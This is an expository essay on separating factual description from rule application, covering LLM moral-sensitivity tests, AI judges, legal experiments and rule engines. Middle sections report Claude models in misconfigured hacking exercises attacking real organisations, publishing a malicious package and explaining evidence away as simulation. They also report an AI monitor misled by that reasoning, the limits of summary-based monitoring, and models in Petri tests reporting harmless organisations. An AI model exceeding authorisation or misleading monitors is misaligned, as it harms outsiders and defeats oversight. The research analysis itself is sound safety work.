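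| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three of the six did significantly worse at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini was better than the public at naming missing information, so a model may overlook facts it was given and still be good at noticing gaps. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

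These results fit the idea that describing a case and judging it can fail separately, but the experiment cannot establish that. All respondents reasoned from their own lists of features, so the experiment does not show how Claude would have judged a story from a better list. The assessors also had no agreed list of correct features. They picked the answer they thought was better, and style may have influenced them.

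The second set of stories was new as well as noisier, and the models may have done well on the first set because they had seen those stories before. Kilov and colleagues also compared the models with the best of several human answers to each story, rather than with the answer of an average member of the public. This makes the models' good results in the first experiment more impressive and their poor results in the second less damning.

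### Newer models and irrelevant details

Those six models are now old. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 wrote to their specifications. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case as written, then again after the researchers added something irrelevant. The additions were short emotional or neutral anecdotes before the case, extra details inside it, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

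To compare the lists without human graders, the researchers used software that turns a text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of texts with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the directions are the same. Features from unrelated cases had average similarities of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Features from the same case, with and without the irrelevant material, averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The models often listed more or fewer features after the change, but the content stayed close. A much smaller and weaker model dropped to about the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of distraction, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

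A stable list can still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a model would look perfectly stable if it produced the same generic list for every case, or if it overlooked the same crucial fact both times. Averaging can also hide a single omission, because the method matches each feature with its closest counterpart in the other list and averages the results. In the pay-cut case, one list might omit the email of protest. If that feature has no counterpart closer than 0.60 but the other nine match at 0.86, the average is still about 0.83.

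MORPH-1K also makes the moral issues easier to find than the second experiment of 2025 did. The researchers accepted a case only if it contained at least as many moral words as non-moral ones, according to a standard dictionary of moral language, and they favoured the clearest examples. The extra details diluted this vocabulary, but the editing was not meant to remove it. The newer models therefore ignored clutter in cases whose wording still pointed to the moral issues. How well they would find the same issues in neutral wording is unknown.

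### Summaries written by AI graders

People who oversee AI systems increasingly read descriptions written by other AI systems, because the systems do far more than anyone could read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), explained how Anthropic monitored a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be part of an ordinary software test or of a click farm, a scheme that cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A reader may be able to tell which only by looking at many requests together.

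The monitoring works in two stages. An AI model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text), into a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. A model then reads up to several hundred summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. The system is given a list of known kinds of harm and instructed to flag others too. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

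Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They rated the summaries for accuracy (no invented content) and completeness (no important omissions). They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Even with these good results, a report based on 200 summaries would include about eight that are not accurate enough.

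The reports were harder to check. A reviewer read the report first and, if it appeared to show misuse, opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This protects an innocent user whose report wrongly suggests misuse, but it does much less to catch a harmful user whose summaries left out the harmful part, because nothing in the report gives the reviewer a reason to open the original interactions. Officials who read AI summaries of asylum interviews run a similar risk.

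Another tool, Petri, produces both the behaviour and the description of it. Anthropic released it in October 2025 to test how AI models behave in simulated situations. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the software tools, a target model responds, and a judge model reads the transcript and scores the target for behaviours such as deception. According to HackerNoon, the judge first extracts highlights and citations from the transcript, then bases its analysis on them. For the tests in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judge models from different companies scored each transcript independently.

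Anthropic has since released a third version and handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge now writes a summary, a list of highlights and a justification for every score above the minimum, all with references to numbered messages in the transcript. Readers can check each claim against the message it cites, which makes it easy to catch anything the judge invented. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no reference to a message the judge passed over. Meridian Labs intends the highlights to let readers follow the audit without opening the transcript, but readers who do this rely on the judge's selection.

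Petri also scores the quality of the audit. Meridian Labs advises users to check first whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and whether the target recognised the test. If the scenario made no sense, users can learn little about the target's normal behaviour, even from an accurate description of the transcript.

Anthropic's early tests with Petri produced an effect similar to that of loaded wording. The researchers gave models routine office work in a fictional organisation and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report the organisation even when the documents made clear that its conduct, such as releasing clean water into the sea or adding sugar to sweets, hurt nobody. Anthropic suspected that the models were following a familiar kind of story, in this case a scandal, more than they were trying to prevent harm.

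### Michigan's unanswered questionnaires

The Michigan system that falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud treated claimants' silence as proof of fraud. Claimants later sued, and a federal appeal court set out their allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the system found a discrepancy in a claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If no answer came within ten days, it automatically found fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used.

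Lawyers for claimants also objected to the way the system handled earnings. It took the wages an employer reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose somebody earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. The system would show earnings of $500 in every week, including the weeks of the claim. The employer's total was correct, but the claimant would wrongly appear to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits.

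An agency has to decide some cases without an answer from the claimant, and the US Department of Labor's handbook allows this. But Michigan's system used an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and an unopened message is no evidence of what the claimant intended. Current language models can also decide cases without enough facts, but Michigan's designers built the mistake into the procedure, so it recurred in every case of the same kind.

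### Claude models on the real internet

In several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the models had plenty of evidence but explained it away. Anthropic tests its Claude models on hacking exercises in which the model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. In four exercises, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

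Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered three of the incidents and attributed them mainly to an error of fact. The models had wrong information about their surroundings and, according to the report, took real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added the fourth incident and revised the explanation. It found that the models' reasoning had favoured whatever conclusion let them continue and that the models had been reckless. Anthropic also admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based on what Claude said it believed.

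Unlike appeal judges, Anthropic's researchers could rerun parts of the events without the mistake. They replayed the models from chosen points in three of the transcripts, changed the evidence and counted how often the behaviour changed. An error is material if correcting it changes what the model does.

The model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The researchers later showed each result from the run, in isolation, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of real systems. In the original run, the model had written this in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arises because the researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original reasoning often did not address the question. But for 72% of its actions, the model wrote that the results were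 part of a simulation. It described its situation wrongly even though it had the evidence and could interpret it correctly.

However, the error of fact explains only part of what Mythos 5 did, because improving the model's description of the case did not help much. The researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the surroundings were real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the data stated outright that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

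The failure of an unreleased research model was closer to a simple error of fact. The model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack after recognising a real company. In replays from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, and never when they began with a statement that everything was simulated. So its behaviour depended on what it accepted as fact, but the evidence alone seldom led it to accept that its surroundings were real.

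Claude Opus 4.7 got the main fact right, describing the target in its reasoning as a real company's website. It attacked anyway because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. The researchers asked whether it was authorised, and it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The instructions had not stated which systems were off limits, and the model had treated that omission as permission.

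Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, which still acted against the target in about two-thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases were limited to reading. An explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. The model was wrong about whether anybody had given permission, which is a question of fact, and about whether a similar name and a working connection could amount to permission, which is closer to the application step.

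The fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and repeatedly tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work. Its reasoning almost always treated the outside systems as part of the exercise and never addressed whether the model had permission to attack them.

The replays are imperfect evidence because the researchers' edits may not look like anything the model would have encountered, and because each replay includes the model's earlier steps, which may encourage it to continue in the same way. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the latest item in the transcript, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. An accurate description may therefore come too late to change the behaviour.

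The wrong description also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic ran on the Mythos 5 transcript to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's explanation that the surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Removing the reasoning does not always help, though. With the research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and it flagged nothing when given the instructions, actions and results alone.

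## How a rule is applied to settled facts, and how that goes wrong

Even if the description of the pay-cut case is complete and correct, somebody still has to interpret the rule and check that the paragraph on pay reductions governs the case, which is where the Industrial Commission went wrong with Deborah Rulon. They then have to match the facts to the rule's terms, look for special conditions, such as the one on overtime, and combine the answers into a verdict.

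Researchers can study how a rule is applied to settled facts by giving several decision-makers the same description of those facts. If their verdicts differ, the description cannot be the reason unless someone misread it.

### Five models and 56 rules

He and colleagues include an exchange in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple who seem unaware of a lockdown against a deadly virus want to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 locks them in the lift to keep them safe. When the user says that some time has passed, GPT-4 lets them out because longer confinement might do more harm. "Harm" can cover both infection and imprisonment, and Asimov's law doesn't rank one above the other.

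To measure how common such ambiguity is, the researchers took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the list behind its constitutional AI training, and reworded each as a requirement on a single response. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. The judges all read the same text rather than summaries of it.

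For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. Under one, a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and under the other, it must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

Both rules require a response to express something, whatever the user asked about. Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet formula and gets it in a response that does not mention equality. One judge could call that a violation, while another could find no violation because the rule doesn't apply to spreadsheets. Disagreement about whether a rule applies at all probably explains much of the result.

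The models also differed in how broadly they read a rule. The researchers had each model judge the same responses under a narrow reading and a broad one. Where the two readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict the model gave when it wasn't told how to read the rule. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but to different degrees, and most read a rule against toxicity and racism narrowly. A company that replaces its judging model may therefore change how broadly its rules apply, even if their wording stays the same.

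### Rewriting the rule or instructing the judge

Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an ambiguous rule. Courts usually have to keep the text, but they use precedent, rankings of one law above another, and *canons* (conventions for interpreting legal texts) to limit how judges read it. He et al. tested rewriting and canons on AI judges.

They measured disagreement by Shannon entropy. If a share p of the judges finds that a response complies, the entropy is

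H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among five gives 0.72, and one among twelve gives 0.41.

To test canons, the researchers wrote 12 instructions on how to read a rule. They gave the five judges one instruction at a time for each of the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. But no instruction helped with every rule. Many helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

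To test rewriting, the researchers had a small model propose new wordings and a single judge model apply each one under all 12 instructions. They looked for wordings that produced little disagreement without changing the meaning much. The table shows the average entropy for five rules on 5,000 conversations that were not used to choose the wording.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
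|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery, cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family, property | respect | not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | respect | not contain violations | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize reducing | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimize | prioritize reducing | 0.337 | 0.016 |

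The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a ban. A spreadsheet answer does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly doesn't promote it either, so the judges now agree that it complies. The revision removes the doubt about whether the rule applies, but it also weakens the rule, because a response that describes torture with complete indifference might now pass. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new texts saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions shown here, but He and colleagues still use the torture rule as an example of a subtle shift.

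They also accept that consistent judgments may not be what the author of a rule intended. For example, a rule that every response satisfies would have an entropy of zero. Because one model played all 12 interpreters in this test, the results do not show that different models would agree on the new wording.

### Changing the law and the sympathy separately

Agreement among judges is easier to measure than correctness, which requires cases with a known answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an experiment that legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed for 31 US federal judges. Participants decide an appeal by a former army chief convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia by supporting the forces that committed them. They get a statement of agreed facts, the trial court's judgment, arguments from both sides and one precedent.

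The experiment independently varies the precedent and the defendant. The precedent should affect the verdict, but the defendant's character should not. In half the cases, the precedent requires proof that the defendant specifically directed his help towards the crimes, which points to overturning the conviction. In the other half, it says no such proof is necessary. The defendant is either a remorseful Croat who later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

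The federal judges gave the precedent little weight and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. Law students in a later experiment followed the precedent more and cared less about sympathy. OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved like the students. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) describes attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

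War crimes appeals are unusual, so for *Silicon Formalism* the same researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case about a car accident. A passenger is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and the court has set her damages for pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The only question is which state's law applies. A Wyoming court uses the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which *Silicon Formalism* takes to be the state where both people live.

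| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The experiment also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, which gave eight versions in all. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had earlier given the case to 61 federal judges. Each judge had 50 minutes and received a colleague's findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the full text of the legal sources.

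The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about what chance would give. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. Only older models without built-in reasoning did worse than the judges, and not by much. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic person.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks. "Correct" means the answer the designers intended, but South Dakota's test leaves a judge some room to weigh other connections with a state. The two courts' tests differ in content as well as precision, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of vagueness. Some judges also made mistakes about the facts rather than the law, such as the one who misread where the defendant lived, so a wrong verdict may come from careless reading even when every judge gets the same findings.

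Posner does not regard strict rule-following as a clear advantage. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Judges who depart from the letter of the law may be avoiding an injustice that lawmakers did not foresee. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against the justice of the case, while models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and vice versa. Unlike Posner and Saran, Katz and Zamir found that mentioning sympathy or asking for a prediction made models somewhat less rigid, though still far more so than people.

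### What counts as reasonable

A rule that depends on where an accident happened is easy to apply, but one that depends on whether a pay cut is "unreasonable" requires judgment in each case. Lawyers call the first kind *rules* in the narrow sense, such as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and the second kind *standards*, such as reasonable care.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked about half of their 500 participants to put numbers on 25 legal standards, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should reasonably give before entering a flat. The other half gave the ideal number instead. The researchers also asked 26 models for the reasonable numbers, 20 times each. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed number. The models also favoured governments and companies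 more than the human participants did, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

The questions included almost no facts, so the study shows the models' starting assumptions rather than how they would judge a full case. Those assumptions could still matter in the pay-cut case, because a model that starts with a fixed idea of an acceptable cut may give too little weight to the employer's profits. A tendency to favour companies would make that error systematic.

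Some cases have no single right answer. Eric Alston and William Lehr call one class of these "imprecision", where the facts are settled but the legal standard leaves open whether they meet it (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026).

### Rules as code

One way to prevent a language model from misapplying a rule is to let other software apply it. A *rule engine* is a program that stores rules as formal logic. A clerk or a language model extracts the facts from the file, and the engine computes the verdict. For the pay-cut case, the central line might be

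eligible = unreasonable AND objected AND NOT accepted.

The engine returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same inputs, and anybody can inspect the line that produced it.

But a pay slip doesn't show whether a cut is unreasonable. The programmers could have whoever extracts the facts enter "unreasonable: yes", but that moves the hardest part of applying the rule into the description, where a reviewer may mistake it for a fact. Or they could substitute a number, such as any cut above 20%. That makes the decision mechanical but changes the law, because the agency would no longer have to consider the employer's finances. Dividing the work this way may also make verdicts harsher, according to experiments in which people only labelled facts and the rule was then applied by arithmetic.

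The code also depends on interpretation. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Governance for AI* that rule engines such as OpenFisca can run only after experts have translated a legal text into logic. Their own system uses language models for this translation. It looks for passages that impose obligations and, for each one, fills in a form stating whom it covers, its conditions, its exceptions and what it requires. Another model checks the forms, and a logic program can search for cases where one rule requires what another forbids.

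The researchers compared the system's output with human work on four documents. The system found 55% of the relevant passages in a part of the EU's AI Act and 71% to 76% in the other three. The contents of its forms matched the human versions much less closely, with an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the abstract, the researchers call the match close, which fits the search for passages better than the translation. In a separate comparison, the conditions field scored about 0.44 at best. An engine given a wrong condition applies the rule to the wrong cases.

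A model also classified the translated rules by whether they had an objective pass-or-fail test. It classified 86% of the rules from the US health privacy regulation as having one, but only a third of those from the AI Act. On that estimate, most of the obligations in this part of the AI Act would still need somebody's judgment.

### Scores from a checklist

OpenAI made application partly mechanical in a method for training models to handle unsafe requests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Tong Mu and colleagues broke the company's policy into short propositions about a response, such as that it contains an apology, that it judges the user, or that it includes forbidden content. A language model estimated the probability φ that each proposition was true. A linear function turned the probabilities into a score,

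R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

which the researchers added to an ordinary score for helpfulness. They fitted the weights w to sets of example responses so that responses closer to the policy received higher totals. The model in training then learned to produce responses with high totals. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, it reached 97.1, against 91.7 for a model that the researchers had trained on human feedback.

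The function is mechanical, but not all the propositions are factual. Deciding whether a response judges the user takes some judgment, unlike checking whether it contains an apology. A weighted sum also lets strengths compensate for failures. In the pay-cut case, a very unreasonable cut cannot make up for the worker's failure to object, so a designer would need to give a missing objection enough weight to outweigh everything else.

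In 2025, researchers extended the method from one safety policy to many kinds of tasks by using *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a single question. For OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical advice, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A model checks a response against each criterion and adds or subtracts points. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on such scores. They tried both adding up weighted points and giving the whole rubric to a judge model that returned one overall score. The overall score generally worked better, so a language model again did the weighing that OpenAI had assigned to a fitted function.

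A rubric for a single case also moves some of the grader's work to the rubric's author. An author who writes "A good answer tells this patient to seek emergency care" has already applied a general standard of good medical advice to that patient, so the grader only has to check whether the answer gives that advice. If the author overlooked a symptom, an answer that overlooks it too can get full marks.

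### Testing application alone

An agency could test this step with a few hundred pay-cut descriptions that experts accept as complete, keeping the facts fixed and changing the wording of the rule. Some changes, such as replacing "objected" with "protested", should not affect any verdict. But if the rule is changed to require a written objection, every worker who protested only in conversation should lose, and the other verdicts should stay the same. The agency needs both kinds of change, because a program that always answers "ineligible" would pass a test that used only the first kind.

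It should also run each case several times unchanged. *Silicon Formalism* reviews work in which Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked older models which side should win in hypothetical disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. So when a verdict changes after a case is reworded, the rewording may not be the cause. *Generative Misinterpretation*, a critique of legal interpretation by language models, calls the proponents' experimental results "brittle and frequently arbitrary".

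The agency should also compare the verdicts with those of experts who work alone from the same descriptions and may answer that the case is open. Averaging the experts' verdicts can mislead. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares criminal sentences from models and judges with the judges' average sentence. Every model was closer to the average than the judges were, and the paper treats this as a sign of greater accuracy. But a program that always returned the average would get a perfect score, even if all the judges were too harsh. In the car accident case, the judges' majority answer would have been a poor standard for judging other answers. Experts should therefore give reasons, so that the agency can separate disagreements about what the rule means from disagreements about a close case.

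A good result on this test says nothing about the description, because the experts have guaranteed the facts. Let a be the share of cases in which a system applies the rule correctly to the description it gets, and m the share of descriptions with a material error. If there are two possible verdicts and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the share of correct verdicts is

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)m.

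The last term covers cases in which two mistakes cancel out. The test measures *a* while holding *m* at zero. If 10% of real descriptions contain a material error, a system that applies the rule perfectly drops from 100% correct to 90%. A system that is right 52% of the time drops only to 51.6%, because its answers hardly depended on the description.

GPT-5 applied the choice-of-law rules without a mistake. But if the findings of fact had wrongly placed the accident in Kansas instead of Nebraska, applying the rules just as reliably in a Wyoming court would have cost the injured passenger $500,000.

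## Whether description can be kept apart from judgment

An agency can test how a system applies a rule only if experts can settle the facts without also deciding the case. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that anyone can do this. A description has to leave most things out, and the describer needs the rule to know what to keep. Many words for conduct, such as "steal", already pass judgment on it. People also see facts differently when a verdict depends on them. If all this is right, the describer is already judging the case, and an overseer who checks the description and then the application is checking the same judgment twice.

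Each of these claims is at least partly true. They do much more damage to some kinds of separation than to others, though.

### The rule decides what is relevant

In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised the problem as an objection to Immanuel Kant. Kant wanted people to test an act by asking whether they could will everyone to act on the same principle. Anscombe replied that an act fits many descriptions and that the test is useless until someone stipulates which ones count. Kant thought lying was always wrong, and it never occurred to him that the relevant description of a lie might include its circumstances.

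Philosophers call this the problem of relevant descriptions. Onora O'Neill's *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004) quotes an answer from Barbara Herman, a scholar of Kant. On Herman's account, moral training teaches people which features of a situation matter, and they describe it in those terms. So norms influence the description before anybody reaches a judgment.

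In the pay-cut case too, colleagues' pay belongs in the description only because the Colorado statute makes it relevant. A describer who knew nothing about Colorado law would have no reason to find out whether colleagues took the same cut, and might write a paragraph about how the manager broke the news.

So the describer needs the rule to know which questions to answer, but the rule doesn't determine the answers. The statute requires the describer to examine the employer's finances, and the accounts may show a loss or a healthy profit. The rule is the same for every worker who quits over pay, so relying on it doesn't by itself make the description depend on the verdict in one worker's case. It does mean that somebody has to interpret the rule before anyone collects the facts, as in the *Lakeridge* case.

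### Words that already judge

Philosophers call words such as "cruel", "selfish" and "rude" *thick* because they both describe and evaluate. "Wrong" and "bad" are called *thin* because they evaluate without describing much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the label comes from a 1985 book by Bernard Williams, who held that thick concepts are guided by the world and also give people reasons to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) includes "murder" and "betray" among its examples, and "steal" is similar.

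If a thick word consisted of a neutral description plus a separate evaluation, a describer could supply the description and leave the evaluation to the judge. John McDowell argued in 1981 that thick words cannot be split this way. If "cruel" could be, somebody with no grasp of what is bad about cruelty could learn the neutral part and correctly predict which new acts other people would call cruel. McDowell thought that no such outsider could do this, because only people who understand the point of condemning cruel acts can see what those acts have in common. Williams and Hilary Putnam also held that the description and evaluation in a thick concept cannot be separated.

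Other philosophers have found ways to avoid the argument's conclusion. Stephan Burton proposed that a thick word means "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of" a neutral description. "Selfish" would mean bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. An outsider could understand "putting oneself first" and still fail to predict which instances people call selfish, because that depends on details outside the word's meaning. On this account, evaluation and description are separate components even though McDowell is right about the outsider. Blomberg (2007) complains in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* that critics who use McDowell's argument assume too much about what their opponents must believe.

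Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but overseers do not need them to. McDowell's argument counts against using a description to replace an evaluative word, as a rule engine does when it treats every pay cut above 20% as unreasonable. Such an engine will misclassify cases for the reason McDowell gave. A description can still serve as evidence, because the person who decides whether a cut was unreasonable already understands the word and needs only the facts.

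The argument does imply, however, that the describer has to understand the word "unreasonable" in order to choose the facts, even if somebody else decides whether it applies. Colorado's list of factors is open-ended, so no set of questions is complete. Suppose the employer announced the pay cut the day after the worker reported a safety hazard. The paragraph on pay reductions has no item for this, yet anybody who understands "unreasonable" would include it in the description.

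Less formal words work similarly. If a website bans "lewd" posts, two moderators may agree that a photo is an overt sexual display but disagree about whether it is lewd, because one of them rejects the sexual morality behind the word. Neither is contradicting themselves. The describer can report the display, and whoever interprets the site's policy can decide what "lewd" covers.

### Skirts, school meals and dogs

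The most direct evidence against describing first and judging later is an experiment in *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023). It used four invented codes, each with three features that violate it.

- The dress code bans outfits that show a lot of skin, carry text or images, or include short shorts or a short skirt.
- The school meal policy bans meals with a lot of sugar, a significant amount of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
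- The pet code for an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance.
- The forum guidelines ban comments that are negative about characteristics such as race or religion, that threaten somebody, or that use obscene language.

For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, people reported only whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone reported at least one feature. In the normative condition, different people read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

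An item breaks the code if it has any of the features, so labelling the features and then applying the rule by logic should give the same results as asking people directly whether the item breaks the code. But on average, labelling the features produced more violations. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two methods by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and about 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of the individual comments and 37.8% of the meals, rising to 63% of the meals whose features labellers disagreed on substantially.

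For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to mark the feature as present when they were judging a violation.

People who read the code may have judged differently because they knew more about the setting. A skirt that is short for an office may be ordinary at a party. The researchers therefore had a third group label the features after learning the setting but not the code. They asked this group, for example, to consider whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. The group's answers still differed significantly from the direct judgments, and the extra context increased the share of comments with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

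For part of the data, the researchers also tested whether the order of the questions mattered. People gave much the same verdicts whether they judged the violation before or after marking the features. Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it violated the code, made no significant difference either.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments. The classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and flagged more violations where people saw none. On average, their loss in accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

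### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application", but their explanation of the result supports a weaker claim. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody, and that a wrong label on a photo has no such consequence.

A simple formula shows how this could work. Let p be somebody's confidence that a skirt is short, A the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real violation. The person minimises the expected cost by answering yes only when

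p > A / (A + M).

If wrongly calling a skirt short is as bad as wrongly calling it not short, the threshold for calling it short is a confidence of 1/2. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 2/3. Somebody who is 60% sure that the skirt is short would then label it as short when describing the photo but find no violation when applying the dress code, even though they perceived it the same way both times.

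On this reading, the describer and the judge may agree about what they see and differ only in how sure they need to be. The problem is that a yes-or-no label hides the describer's doubt from the judge. If the describer instead reported being 60% sure, or gave the length of the skirt, the judge could still give the benefit of the doubt. The experiment can't confirm this reading, because participants gave only yes-or-no answers, and the prospect of a verdict may have changed what they saw as well as how sure they needed to be.

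An agency also could not repair yes-or-no labels just by requiring more agreement before it counts a violation. For clothes and comments, the average difference regardless of direction was about 10 points, while the average excess of violations was below 8. So the people who judged directly were harsher on some items, and a uniform correction would make the labels for those items worse.

It is also debatable which answers were right. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgments as the target, because a system that automates human judgment ought to reproduce it. But a meal with a lot of sugar violates the meal policy as written. If people judging directly let such meals through out of kindness, a school might rather find that out than have a system copy it.

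The harshness may not carry over to other rules, because in all four codes each feature counts against somebody. In the pay-cut case, "accepted" counts against the worker, but "unreasonable" and "objected" count in the worker's favour. If people say yes too readily when they are only labelling facts, separating the steps could make some benefit decisions more generous.

The experiment did not test the arrangement an agency would most likely use, in which someone who knows the rule reports the facts and somebody else decides. Everyone who knew the code also gave verdicts, and the people who only described the facts did not know it.

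Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with language models, but *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule followed the rule's purpose as well as its text, as people's do. Logic applied to a list of features does not account for purpose, so a gap like the human one would not be surprising in models.

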